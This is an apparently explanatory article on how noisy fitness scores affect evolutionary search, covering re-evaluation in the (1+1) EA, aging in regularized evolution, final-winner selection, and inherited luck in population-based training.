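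The goal in the problem, LeadingOnes, is to find a string of n ones. A string's fitness is the number of ones before its first zero, so 11101111 has a fitness of 3. The search uses the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, or (1+1) EA, the bit-string counterpart of the (1+1)-ES. It copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with a small probability (usually 1/n), and keeps this child if it scores at least as well as the parent. Noise flips bits in a temporary copy of the string just before scoring. In the simplest version, it flips one randomly chosen bit with probability q.

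Antipov and Doerr first consider this noise together with mutations that flip exactly one bit. Without re-evaluation, the expected number of iterations until the search finds the best string and scores it correctly is at most

(1 + q)n² / (1 − q)² + 3q / (2(1 − q))

for any q below 1. If noise affects half of all scorings, this is about 6n², compared with n² when there is no noise. The time still grows with the square of the string's length, as it does without noise.

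An earlier proof shows that, with re-evaluation, the running time grows faster than any power of n unless the noise rate is at most of order n⁻² log n. For a string of n = 512 bits, n⁻² log n is about one noisy scoring in every 42,000.

The difference comes from two kinds of mistake. The first is the lasting lucky score that theorists worried about. Suppose a parent starts with 99 ones, and a mutation breaks bit 60 in its child. If noise flips that bit back during scoring, the child scores 99 and replaces the parent, although its true fitness is only 59. This is rare because the noise has to hit one particular bit. It is also easy to correct, because flipping bit 60 again produces a string with a true fitness of 99, which the search will accept. The mistake happens with a probability of at most q/n per iteration and takes about n/(1 − q) iterations to correct, so it slows the search only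 by a constant factor.

The other mistake occurs only with re-evaluation. The search rescores the good parent, and noise flips bit 20, so the parent scores 19. A child whose bit 60 is wrong scores 59 and replaces the parent. Noise can cause this by flipping any of many leading ones, and children with a wrong bit are common when the string is nearly all ones. The search runs this risk in every iteration. Storing the parent's score avoids it because the stored score never falls.

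Suppose a 512-bit string has 300 leading ones, and noise flips each bit with probability 1/512² during scoring. By a rough calculation, the search with re-evaluation finds an improvement about once in 900 iterations, typically gaining two leading ones. About once in 4,400 iterations, it replaces the parent with a damaged child and loses roughly 100 leading ones.

Antipov and Doerr's experiments used noise that flips each bit independently with probability q/n. They tested strings of 8 to 512 bits at four noise levels, with 128 runs per setting and a limit of 100n² iterations. At the two lowest levels, the search found the best string both with and without re-evaluation. At q = 1/n, the search without re-evaluation took about 0.86n² iterations, as it would with no noise. With re-evaluation, the search never reached the best string within the limit at 512 bits, and the best string it found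 in each run had on average 0.59n leading ones.

At q = 1, noise flips an average of one bit per scoring. With re-evaluation, some runs failed even at 16 bits, and at 512 bits the average best fitness was below 0.10n. Without re-evaluation, all runs but one finished within the limit. The exception was a run on a 256-bit string in which noise hid three zeros in the parent at once, and it took about 1.4 times the limit. The theorem does not cover this noise level. For independent bit flips, it applies only up to a q of about 0.39, and only with a suitable mutation rate.

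### How far the result carries over

The proof relies on a nearby candidate whose true score is as high as the lucky one. LeadingOnes has such a candidate, because repairing the hidden zero makes the stored score correct. An architecture search may have none. If the incumbent's stored score is 95.5% and no architecture within reach is truly better than 94%, a newcomer can replace the incumbent only by getting a lucky score itself. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point, a newcomer with a true score of 94% beats the stored score about 7% of the time, and later candidates must then beat its even higher score.

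LeadingOnes also has an unusual error distribution. Noise raises a string's score only if it flips particular zeros, but flipping any of the leading ones lowers it, so scores that are too high are much rarer than scores that are too low. Errors in measured accuracy are more symmetrical. Antipov and Doerr also assume that mutation changes candidates more than noise changes their scores, which makes a mistake easier to correct than to repeat. This assumption fails in a late-stage search for gains of a tenth of a point when the noise is one point.

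They expect similar results on other problems, because their explanation does not depend on the details of LeadingOnes. Results on OneMax, where fitness is the number of ones in the string, support this. Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013), in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*, showed that a (1+1) EA with stored scores can solve OneMax in reasonable time even when noise affects nearly every scoring. With re-evaluation, the tolerable noise rate is only of order log n / n. But OneMax is also a bit-string problem, and in it noise can change a score by at most one and a better string is always one flip away.

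Antipov and Doerr also cite a counterexample, an ant-colony algorithm that builds routes by reinforcing the best ones found so far. When travel times are random, it essentially cannot find shortest paths if it keeps its old scores, because a route may have been quick once by chance and there may be no other route that is truly that quick. With re-evaluation, it copes well with the same kind of noise.

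In all these proofs, re-evaluation replaces the parent's old score with a single new one, which discards information every time. Averaging the old and new scores would make an unlucky rescoring much less dangerous. If the incumbent, with a true score of 90% and a stored score of 92%, gets four more scores that average 90%, its mean is 90.4%, and one bad score among them would do little harm.

*LUCIE* (Lecarpentier, Templier and colleagues, 2022) stores all of a candidate's past scores and calculates a confidence interval around their average. To choose which candidates to keep, it rescores the one just inside the surviving group that could most plausibly be worse than it looks, and the one just outside that could most plausibly be better. It repeats this until their intervals no longer overlap or the generation's budget runs out.

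A one-parent version provably solves LeadingOnes in order n² generations under a broad class of noise of any strength. Each generation can require many scorings, which the bound does not count.

Lecarpentier and colleagues compared LUCIE with plain elitism, which scored every candidate once per generation, and with a search that scored each candidate ten times. On 10-bit problems with no noise, plain elitism learned fastest. When random errors were as large as the full range of scores, plain elitism made no progress and LUCIE did best. On three simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, LUCIE also did best at moderate and high noise, but plain elitism did at least as well at low noise.

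A stored score can therefore be a useful threshold for new candidates even if it is a poor estimate of the incumbent's quality. The results on bit strings show how quickly a search reaches the best string, not how accurate the stored scores are. If the true gains are large compared with the noise, storing scores is a sensible way to save effort. When the gains become small, averaging repeated scores is safer than keeping a lucky score or replacing it with a new one.

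### Thresholds and larger populations

A search can also require a new candidate to beat its parent by some margin before replacing it. Qian and colleagues tested this on OneMax with a rescored parent. A margin of one point raised the tolerable noise rate from order log n / n to at least 18%, and a margin of two points raised it to nearly 100%.

The margin of two works because the noise is limited. A child that is truly one point worse can gain at most one point by luck while the parent loses at most one, so the child can never appear two points better. The same margin blocks real progress. When only one zero is left, the final improvement is worth one point, so the search accepts it only if noise exaggerates it, and without noise the search could stay there forever.

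Qian and colleagues fixed this with a smoother rule. The search always accepts an apparent gain of two or more, and accepts an apparent gain of one with probability 1/(5n). They proved that this search solves OneMax in polynomial time at any noise rate, although their upper bound is of order n⁸.

If errors are normally distributed, they have no upper limit, so no margin can exclude every false gain. The margin has to balance false gains against missed ones, as Hu and Tang's threshold does. The same trade-off applies to acceptance rules for language-model loops.

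Larger populations can make re-evaluation much more tolerant of noise. Antipov and colleagues studied a version of the search that makes several children from the parent in each iteration and compares the best-scoring child with the rescored parent. On OneMax, if the number of children is at least a constant times log n, the search takes about as long as it would without noise, even when a constant fraction of scorings are noisy. With a single child, the tolerable noise rate falls roughly in proportion to log n / n.

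With that many children, at least one is very likely to be an exact copy of the parent. If noise gives the parent a bad score, a copy with a normal score can still take its place. The result also holds for a search that always discards the parent. In the earlier proofs, re-evaluation is dangerous largely because one unlucky score and one damaged child can decide the outcome.

Kruisselbrink found that tripling or nearly tripling the number of children in evolution strategies let the search get closer to the optimum under noise, but made it progress more slowly for the same number of scorings.

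### Confidence inherited from relatives

Late candidates may be more trustworthy than their own few scores suggest. evolution.ml's *How Confidence in Performance Accumulates Over Evolution* discusses why evolutionary searches choose winners more reliably than expected, given that the apparent best in a large, noisy population should often be merely lucky. It proposes that each candidate consists of parts that the search has already tested many times in its ancestors. If a design has descended through 50 generations of small changes, its relatives' scores are also evidence about its quality.

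The accompanying demonstration ran differential evolution on a numerical problem with noisy scores. Differential evolution makes new candidates by adding the difference between two members of the population to a third. The demonstration also used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a candidate's fitness from the scores of similar candidates and gives a confidence interval for the prediction. As the search tested more candidates near the best one, the confidence interval for the best candidate's fitness narrowed and the prediction got closer to the true value.

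The evidence is one run on one problem, but the reasoning is sound where similar candidates have similar true fitness. It is less convincing for neural architectures if a small edit can break a network. Moreover, the increased confidence applies only to the model's prediction, which uses the scores of all the candidates, including those that lost. The winner's own score is as inflated as before, and averaging only its surviving ancestors' scores would add further bias, because the search chose them for their high scores.

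Relatives can also share an error. If a whole lineage has been scored on the same 5,000 images, its members are likely to benefit from the same luck in which images were chosen. More scores then make the model's estimate of performance on those images more precise, but provide little information about performance on new ones.

### Choosing the final winner

At the end of a run, someone has to choose one candidate to use. Choosing the one with the highest stored score would favor candidates with lucky scores, which accumulate during the search. The best candidate may not be in the last generation, so it makes sense to rescore promising candidates from several generations.

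Jaśkowski and Kotłowski (2008), in *On Selecting the Best Individual in Noisy Environments*, compared ways to divide a fixed number of scorings among candidates when choosing the best one. The usual method scores every candidate equally often and takes the highest average. A knockout method scores every candidate a few times, drops the worse half, and repeats with the survivors, adding the new scores to the old. With 64 candidates and about 640 scorings, the usual method scores each candidate ten times. The knockout method scores the candidates dropped in the first round five times each and the two finalists 30 times each.

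Their best practical method scores every candidate once, then adds scorings one at a time. For each candidate, it squares the gap between that candidate's average score and the leader's, then multiplies the result by the number of times the candidate has been scored. For the leader, it uses the gap to second place. The next scoring goes to the candidate with the lowest value, whose position is the least certain.

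In simulations with normally distributed fitness and noise, the adaptive method usually did nearly as well as a benchmark that was given the true spread and the noise level. The equal method was far less efficient, especially with many candidates. When the noise was as large as the true spread, the equal method needed 2.9 times as many scorings to match the adaptive method for 32 candidates, and 51 times as many for 1,024. When the noise was eight times the true spread, it needed 1.7 times as many for 32 candidates and 12 times as many for 1,024.

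More candidates did not always help. With 8,192 scorings and noise eight times the true spread, the adaptive method's winners were best with 512 candidates and worse with 1,024, because the initial scoring of all 1,024 used too much of its budget. Jaśkowski and Kotłowski point out that discarding half of the candidates unscored would have given a better result.

Re-evaluating only a short list of finalists gives much of the benefit. Suppose five candidates have the same score from a search in which true fitness and scoring noise each had a standard deviation of one point. The candidates' true fitness still varies with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Scoring each one 16 more times, for 80 scorings in total, and choosing the best new average gives a winner about 0.8 points better than a random choice among the five. The winner's new average is too high by only about 0.1 points.

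These figures apply only if the noise changes each time a candidate is scored. Otherwise, the finalists need new examples or new training runs. Real and colleagues did part of this when they retrained their 20 best architectures. Choosing among the finalists still relies on noisy scores, so an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality requires a final test on held-out examples that were not used to choose it.

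## Aging in regularized evolution

Regularized evolution, the architecture search that Real and colleagues introduced, removes its oldest model in every cycle, regardless of its score. This rule, called aging, limits how long a lucky score can influence the search and needs no extra training runs. Real and colleagues suggested that aging works because it filters out models that scored well by luck. Many later searches adopted the rule, mostly for a different reason.

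### The algorithm

The search keeps its 100 models in a queue, in the order it trained them. In each cycle it samples 25 of them with replacement and trains a mutated copy of the one with the highest score. It then adds this child to the back of the queue and removes the oldest model from the front. A separate history keeps every model and its score. After training 20,000 models, the search returns the one with the highest score in that history.

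An architecture consists of two small modules, called cells, which the network repeats many times. Each cell combines its inputs in five stages. Each stage applies two operations, such as convolution and pooling, and adds the results. A mutation changes one operation or connection, except in 5% of cycles, when the search trains an exact copy of the parent. Real and colleagues chose the 5% rate arbitrarily and did not tune it.

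Standard tournament selection differs only in that it removes the worst of the 25 sampled models instead of the oldest in the population. The top scorer is then almost never removed, because it could be the worst of a sample only if it were drawn all 25 times.

With aging, the population is the last 100 models trained. Every child enters it regardless of its score, so good and bad training luck balance out on average. Without aging, models stay in the population because they scored well. If all architectures were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of one point, about half of the non-aging population would end the search with scores at least 2.8 points too high.

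### How aging could filter out luck

Real and colleagues offer their explanation as speculation. Training noise sometimes gives an ordinary architecture a high score. Without aging, that lucky model may stay in the population for the whole search and produce many children, so the search concentrates on an ordinary design. With aging, an architecture can outlast its 100 cycles only if its children inherit it, and each child has to be trained from scratch. If the child scores badly, the search does not select it as a parent and the architecture disappears. An architecture therefore has to train well repeatedly to survive, so the search selects architectures rather than individual trained models. Real and colleagues call this regularization because it keeps the search from fitting the training noise.

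Arithmetic supports the first half of the argument. The top-scoring model becomes the parent whenever it is among the 25 draws, which happens in 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, of cycles. If it stays on top for all of its 100 cycles, it leaves about 22 children, while the average model leaves one. Without aging, it would keep having children until a new model beat its score. With one point of noise, an equally good new model beats a score that is three points too high about once in 740 trainings. By then the lucky model would have about 160 children. If it stayed on top for the whole search, it would have about 4,400.

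Aging therefore limits a lucky model's influence, but one such model can still be the parent of more than 20 of the next 100 models.

The second half of the argument, that an architecture must keep training well, is weaker. On average, only about one of the 22 children is an exact copy, and the chance that none is comes to roughly one in three. The others differ from the parent by one operation or connection, so their scores are evidence about the parent's design only if small changes usually have small effects. A truly excellent architecture can also disappear from the population if the search never copies it exactly and its mutated children are worse.

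A family continues as long as one of its members scores high enough to win tournaments, even if its children do not train well on average. If all 22 children were as good as their parent, the best of them would still score about 1.9 points too high on average, so an ordinary family can survive by being lucky again. Other families can be lucky too, and the truly better ones will produce winning scores more often. But judging a design by the best of its children's scores is less reliable than averaging them.

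The hardware also affected how many such tests a design went through. Real and colleagues ran each search on 450 graphics processors for about seven days, with one processor per model. Training a model took just under four hours, but the 100 cycles it spent in the population took only about 50 minutes, so most parents had left before their children finished training. Over the week, a lineage could pass through about 40 generations, each with a new training run. It could also collect about 40 mutations, in an architecture with only 40 operations and connections to change. A lineage that survived all those training runs was therefore a series of gradually changing designs, and probably not any single architecture.

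The new training runs also do nothing about item luck, which a lineage keeps for as long as the selection images stay the same.

### Experiments with and without aging

Real and colleagues compared aging with standard tournament selection in small experiments on CPUs, using grayscale images and training each network for only 4 epochs. Of the five settings they tested, three used CIFAR-10 with search spaces of different sizes, one used MNIST (handwritten digits), and one used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They measured the outcome of each search by averaging the accuracy, on separate test images, of the 100 models with the best selection scores.

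Aging did significantly better in four of the five settings. The exception was ImageNet, where each run was extremely short because training on so many images took so long. In the two settings with larger search spaces, every run with aging beat every run without it. Aging also did better for most of the population and sample sizes tested on grayscale CIFAR-10, so its advantage did not depend on one particular choice of those sizes.

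The test images remove most of the item luck from this comparison, but the training luck remains because the accuracies are those of the networks trained during the search. Judging by Jordan's experiments with CIFAR-10 networks, that luck can be considerable after 4 epochs. The results therefore show that aging found more accurate trained models, but they are less direct evidence that it found better recipes.

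The full-scale experiments consisted of only three runs: one with aging, a comparable one without it, and another without it that used the settings of an earlier study. The results agreed with those of the small experiments, but a single run of each kind cannot show how much results vary between runs.

To test the luck explanation more directly, Real and colleagues built a toy problem in which noise was meant to be the only difficulty. Each candidate is a string of D bits, and its true fitness is the fraction of bits that are zero. Each score adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, chosen to match the one-percentage-point noise in their networks' scores. Each search could score 10,000 strings. They tuned the two methods separately for every D, averaging 100 simulations for each combination of settings.

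The methods did about equally well when D was small. Aging pulled ahead as D grew, and it was never worse.

Increasing D makes each improvement smaller relative to the noise. One bit is worth 1/D, so a single improvement is ten times the standard deviation of the noise in 10 dimensions, equal to it in 100, and a tenth of it in 1,000. If the luck explanation is right, aging's advantage should therefore grow with D, and it does. But a larger cube also takes more steps to search, and aging might help with that for some other reason. Running the same cubes without noise would separate the two possibilities, but Real and colleagues report no such control. They call the evidence circumstantial and leave further verification to later work.

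Even so, the toy result supports noise as the cause. The cube has no dead ends, because changing any remaining 1 to a 0 always improves the string. Without noise, a search could keep its best strings and improve them, so discarding them would have little benefit.

The toy problem is OneMax with zeros in place of ones. Stored scores did little harm in Qian and colleagues' version of OneMax, but the noise there could change a score by at most one bit. The toy problem's noise has a standard deviation of ten bits in a 1,000-dimensional cube, so a lucky stored score can be far better than later candidates are likely to get.

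The amount of luck that aging has to filter out depends on how the search trains its models. *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020) reports an average standard deviation of 0.16 points in final validation accuracy for 500 architectures trained with five seeds each. That is about a sixth of the noise in Real and colleagues' search, which trained small networks briefly. It was still difficult to rank the best architectures correctly from one training run each.

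### Exploration as a rival explanation

Aging might help even if every score were exact. When a search removes only weak candidates, a very fit one may never die. *Death in Genetic Algorithms* (2021) describes how such an individual leaves many offspring, so the population becomes uniform and the search settles too early. Removing candidates by age forces the search to keep exploring. Real and colleagues give this reason too, noting that aging keeps the search from focusing on good models too soon.

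*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a tool that evolves mathematical formulas to fit scientific data. PySR replaces the oldest formula instead of the worst, to keep the population from specializing too quickly. There is little luck for aging to filter out, because the same formula normally gets the same error each time PySR scores it on the same data, even if the data are noisy.

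PySR also stores the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity, and by default it replaces about 5% of each population with stored formulas after every round of evolution. This restores good formulas that were removed only because of their age, but in a search with noisy training it would bring back parents that had scored well by luck. Cranmer adopted aging because it had succeeded in architecture search, so its use in PySR is not independent evidence that aging helps.

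*FreeREA* (2022) describes an architecture search that scores networks without training them. The search also removes the oldest candidate, and the stated purpose is again to increase exploration.

*Guided Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search With Efficient Performance Estimation* (Lopes, Santos and colleagues, 2022) independently compared removing the oldest model with removing the worst. In each cycle, the search creates several children, ranks them with a quick test that needs no training, and trains only the most promising one. The comparison used NAS-Bench-201, a table of training results for 15,625 small architectures, so the search could look up scores instead of training the networks. Average validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.56% when the oldest model was removed and 91.30% when the worst was removed. Lopes and colleagues attribute the difference to extra exploration.

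The difference is in the expected direction, but the evidence for it is weak. Each average comes from five runs, and the gap falls just short of significance at the 5% level. In the same paper, 25 runs of the aging version with the standard settings averaged 91.26%, lower than either average. The search also selects for validation accuracy, so both averages may be inflated.

NAS-Bench-101, a table of recorded results, would allow a cleaner test because it holds three training runs for each of about 423,000 architectures. Aging and non-aging searches could first score architectures with one randomly chosen run per lookup, then with the average of all three. If aging's advantage shrank when the searches used averages, noise would explain much of it. If the advantage stayed the same, exploration would be the better explanation. Neither Real and colleagues nor Lopes and colleagues report such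 an experiment.

There is better evidence that noise harms architecture search. Dushatskiy and Alderliesten (2022), in *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search*, averaged each architecture's accuracy over several training runs with different seeds and different splits of the data. They kept the total number of training runs the same, so a search with more repeats tried fewer architectures. All the search algorithms they tested found better architectures when the scores were less noisy. This supports the premise of the luck explanation but doesn't show that aging is the remedy. Aging also uses repeated training less effectively than averaging, because it never combines an architecture's old score with its new one.

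### When repeated training collects luck

In one set of experiments, retraining had nearly the opposite effect to the one Real and colleagues proposed. In *BRP-NAS*, Dudziak, Chau and colleagues (2020) built a search around a model that predicts which of two architectures is better. The search trains the architectures ranked highest by this model, once each. On NAS-Bench-201, it needed less than half as many trained models as regularized evolution to find good architectures, but regularized evolution overtook it when the searches ran long enough.

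Dudziak and colleagues traced this to repeated training. Regularized evolution often retrained the same architecture, and each repeat gave that architecture another chance at a good seed. To test this explanation, they ran one experiment in which every architecture had a single fixed result, so retraining could not produce a luckier score, and another in which regularized evolution could not train the same architecture twice. The results confirmed that regularized evolution's late lead came from the repeats, and the lead was proportional to the training noise. The noise also raised the accuracy of the best model found by almost two percentage points.

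The two accounts are compatible because they concern different parts of the algorithm. Retraining limits how long a lucky result can influence the population, but the history keeps every result, and more training runs make an exceptional one more likely. The best score in the history can therefore rise even when the search has found no better recipe. For example, with one point of noise, a recipe that averages 93% will have a best score of about 94.5% after ten runs, and its best score will beat a single run of a recipe that averages 94% about two times in three.

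This can be real progress only if the search's output is the trained network instead of the architecture. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), which reproduced regularized evolution on NAS-Bench-101, treats the architecture as the output. It reports each architecture's mean test accuracy over three training runs, because other people will train the architecture again.

*Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that every search algorithm did worse after the researchers reduced the noise on a small version of ImageNet, where results were especially noisy. They measured each search by the test error of the architecture with the best validation result so far. A lucky training run can improve both the validation result and the test error, so reducing the noise may have removed lucky results without making the chosen architectures worse.

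Dudziak and colleagues call their finding an edge case. It appeared only with strong training noise and after the search had trained many models. It did not appear when they limited how slow the chosen network could be, or on the larger NAS-Bench-101, where a search is presumably less likely to return to the same architecture. They did not test evolution without aging, which can also return to old architectures, so the finding is a warning about repeated training in general.

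### The architecture that the search returns

Aging affects which models reproduce but not how the final model is chosen. The search returns the highest-scoring model in its history, even if that model left the population long ago. Its score is the highest of 20,000, each from a single training run, so it is subject to the full winner's curse.

Real and colleagues enlarged and retrained the 20 best models, then selected the one with the highest validation accuracy as AmoebaNet-A.

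Retraining enlarged versions of the networks tested something slightly different from the search, since the best small network may not be the best large one. Choosing the top scorer among the retrained networks brought back some of the winner's curse, but the published error rate comes from test images that weren't used to make the choice. AmoebaNet-A, with 3.2 million parameters, had an error of 3.34% ± 0.06 percentage points on those images. NASNet-A, an architecture from an earlier search by reinforcement learning, had an error of 3.41% with 3.3 million parameters. The gap of 0.07 points is too small to establish that AmoebaNet-A is the better architecture.

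A much larger AmoebaNet-A reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time. The search had used only CIFAR-10, so luck on the particular images used for selection could not have inflated this figure.

Real and colleagues also decided in advance to leave all their tuning runs out of their plots, because the best ones would have been partly lucky. These runs covered five combinations of population and sample size for evolution and eight learning rates for reinforcement learning. The team chose another architecture, AmoebaNet-C, by its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, which made those images a selection set. They had intended to report its results only on ImageNet.

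### Aging in later searches

Some later searches changed the aging rule in ways that make it less effective against luck. *EENA* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2019) removes the worst model half of the time and the oldest the other half. Each child model also starts from its parent's trained weights and trains for only a few more epochs. This saves a lot of computing, but the child can inherit some of its parent's training luck along with the design, so its score is a less independent test of the design.

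*DARLEI* (2023) stays closer to the original argument. It evolves simulated reinforcement learning agents and scores each one only once, during its initial training. One of its stated reasons for aging is to counteract "initially fortunate genotypes", meaning designs that did well early by luck.

Researchers still use aging through PySR. *Interpretable Robotic Friction Learning via Symbolic Regression* (2025) uses PySR to find formulas for friction in robots and describes aging as a way to avoid early convergence. *SymTorch* (2026) uses PySR to approximate neural networks with formulas.

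Program searches driven by language models usually keep their best candidates instead. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) describes FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two such systems, as keeping an archive of high-scoring programs and using a language model to change or combine them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) gives the replacement rule for OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Each cell of the archive holds one program, and a new program replaces the one in its cell only if it scores strictly higher.

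This is elitism with stored scores, applied separately to each cell. A program with a lucky score can hold its cell for the rest of the run and remain available as a parent, but it blocks only newcomers to that cell. If a program always gets the same score on the same data, the only luck left is item luck, which removing old programs would not correct. If the score depends on random training or sampled text, the archive can fill with lucky programs, as a population without aging can.

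It is often hard to judge from published results how much this matters. *Lineage Is Memory* cites a 2026 audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking. The audit found no comparison with random search on the same budget for any of them, and no report of how much results varied between repeated runs on an untouched test set.

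## Population-based training and inherited luck

A child in regularized evolution trains from scratch, so it does not inherit its parent's training luck. In population-based training, a copy starts from its parent's trained weights and inherits the luck that went into them. This helps anyone who wants to use the trained model but misleads anyone who wants to reuse the hyperparameters, because it makes the hyperparameters look responsible for performance that came from lucky weights.

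### Training, copying and changing hyperparameters

The models start with different random weights and hyperparameters. When a weak model copies a stronger one, the search changes the copied hyperparameters slightly, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues training from the copied weights.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared game-playing agents every 1 to 10 million steps of play and translation models every 2,000 training steps. With enough processors, the search takes about as long as training one model.

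The search produces a trained model and a schedule, which is the sequence of hyperparameter values that the final model and its ancestors trained with. A schedule can work better than any constant setting, since a learning rate that starts high and falls later is often best. Other people can reuse the schedule to train their own models.

On DeepMind Lab, a collection of 3D game levels, the best agent in a population of 40 averaged 106% of human performance. Random search, which trains the same number of agents with fixed random hyperparameters and no copying between them, reached 93%.

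### Where lucky scores fade and where they return

A lucky score lasts only until the search scores the model again. Jaderberg and colleagues scored a game-playing agent by its last ten episodes, so a lucky episode stopped counting after ten more. Other agents may copy an agent that leads by luck, but the copies will probably score no better than average in the next round. The mistake still does harm, because each copy overwrites the weights of the lower-scoring agent.

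Item luck does not fade in this way. The translation models competed on the same news sentences in every round, for up to 200 rounds. They beat the baseline by 0.52 BLEU points on those sentences and by 0.35 on a test set. BLEU rates how closely a translation matches a human one. The test sentences came from a different year, and the same improvement can raise BLEU more on one set than on another, so overstatement may explain only part of the difference.

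The winner's curse again applies in full when the search ends and returns the model with the highest current score. If 40 agents are equally good and each score averages ten episodes, the top score is too high by about 0.7 standard deviations of a single episode's result. Averaging 512 episodes would reduce this to about 0.1.

This inflation can also distort a comparison with random search. By the end of a run, the agents in population-based training are mostly close relatives with similar true fitness, so luck largely decides which one scores highest. Random search ends with agents of very different quality, so the best agent usually does get the top score. Suppose the noise is five points and the spread in true fitness is two points for population-based training and 20 for random search. With 40 agents each, the Gaussian formula gives an inflation of 10.0 points for population-based training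 and 2.6 for random search. Rescoring the top few agents on many fresh episodes would remove most of this bias without any more training.

Jaderberg and colleagues took a precaution of this kind with image generators. They selected generators by one automatic quality score and reported another, which used a different image classifier. The selected generator had a reported score of 6.89, compared with 6.45 for the baseline. If they had instead taken the highest reported score that any generator reached at any time, the figures would have been 7.02 and 6.48, and the gain would have grown from 0.44 to 0.54.

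### Lucky weights and undeserved credit

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from the rewards it happens to find. One agent may stumble on a distant reward early and learn how to reach it, while another with the same hyperparameters never does. The lucky agent really is better, and its copies inherit the improvement. Jaderberg and colleagues note that copying quickly spreads agents that were "lucky in environment exploration", so the whole population benefits.

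However, the losers also copy the lucky agent's hyperparameters, which may have had nothing to do with its success. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a neutral gene variant becomes common because it sits next to a useful one.

An agent's score can be weak evidence about its hyperparameters even when it measures the trained agent well. Suppose the agents' scores vary with a standard deviation of three points because of the weights they have built up, one point because of their current hyperparameters, and one point because of scoring noise. The total variance is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so the score has a reliability of 10/11, or 0.91, as a measure of the trained agent, but only 1/11, or 0.09, as a measure of the hyperparameters. The best of 32 agents would lead the average by 6.9 points, of which 6.2 would be real, including only 0.6 from its hyperparameters.

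Over many rounds, good hyperparameters can still win, because the improvement they bring in each round stays in the weights. But a single round of copying gives little evidence of how good the hyperparameters are.

One way to reduce the problem is to judge hyperparameters by how much an agent has improved since the last round. A variant called PB2 does this by fitting a statistical model to the changes in agents' scores and using the model to choose new hyperparameters (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2026, *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*). Subtracting the earlier score removes most of the inherited advantage but adds a second scoring error. In the example above, the reliability for hyperparameters would rise from 0.09 to 0.33, though luck during the latest stretch of training would lower it again.

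Jaderberg and colleagues tried copying weights and hyperparameters separately on four DeepMind Lab levels, with 20 agents each. Higher scores are better.

| Level | Random search | Copy hyperparameters only | Copy weights only | Copy both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory task | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Laser tag | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Maze with random goal | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

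Copying both weights and hyperparameters beat random search on all four levels. Copying only the hyperparameters did worse than random search on three levels, and much worse on two of them. This would happen if the hyperparameters got credit they didn't deserve, since the losing agents would copy a lucky agent's hyperparameters without the weights that made it good. But hyperparameters that suit a well-trained agent may also be wrong for one that is further behind. The table has one number per level and no error ranges, so it isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

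### Training again with the discovered schedule

A direct test of a schedule is to train a new model with it from scratch, using a new random seed. If the original model performed well because of the schedule, the new one should do about as well.

In image classification, learning-rate schedules found by population-based training also worked well for new networks. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) reports five experiments, each with 50 networks, that used the method to set the learning rate of an ImageNet classifier. The selected networks averaged 70.9% accuracy on the test images, and new networks trained with the same schedules averaged 71.7%. The new networks had slightly more training data, because they could also use the 10,000 images that the search had reserved for selection.

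Population-based training produced poor schedules because it lowered the learning rate too early, not because of luck. Lowering the rate usually raises accuracy at once, so the method did it too soon and lost later progress. A schedule tuned by hand reached 76.6%.

Chebykin and colleagues ran the same kind of test with their own version of population-based training. On three sets of small images, the new networks were as accurate as the originals or slightly more so. On CIFAR-100, for example, the originals reached 73.0% accuracy in the search, and the new networks reached 73.4%.

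The result was different for Humanoid, where an agent learns to make a simulated human body run. The original agents scored 9,272, and new agents trained with their schedules scored 6,939. The new scores also varied much more, with the middle half ranging from 4,372 to 8,887.

Chebykin and colleagues found a similar drop with ASHA, a search that never copies weights. ASHA trains many agents with random hyperparameters and stops the weak ones early. When the researchers reused its best settings, its score fell from 8,241 to 6,197. Both searches lost about a quarter of their performance. Keeping the best of several unstable training runs is enough to select for training luck, even if agents never copy one another.

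The researchers chose the original agents by a validation score and reported a separate test score, so scoring noise probably explains little of the drop. Part of the drop may come from losing the population, which can replace an agent whose training collapses. Jaderberg and colleagues saw such collapses even late in training on Atari games.

The schedules from population-based training still did better on new seeds than the hyperparameters ASHA found, although the two sets of scores overlapped widely. Chebykin and colleagues conclude that in unstable settings it may be better to treat population-based training as a way to train a model than as a way to find hyperparameters.

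### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Before these Humanoid results appeared, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu had measured how poorly settings can perform on new seeds after tuning, in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023). They used one set of seeds during the search, called tuning seeds, and kept separate test seeds for the final evaluation.

The study compared random search, PB2 and DEHB, an evolutionary search that gives most candidates only a short training run. Each search had a budget equal to ten full training runs. The table shows results for Acrobot, in which an agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height. Each cell gives the winner's cost on the tuning seeds, then its cost on the test seeds. Lower costs are better.

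| Tuning seeds per candidate | Random search | DEHB | PB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 → 137 | 71 → 341 | 305 → 354 |
| 3 | 88 → 99 | 76 → 381 | 301 → 411 |
| 5 | 89 → 117 | 79 → 465 | 229 → 472 |
| 10 | 108 → 100 | 156 → 465 | 405 → 474 |

DEHB found the settings that looked best on the tuning seeds, but their cost was more than four times as high on the test seeds. A fair comparison would have ranked random search first. If a researcher reported tuning-seed results for a new method and test-seed results for its rivals, the new method could appear far better even if it were no better.

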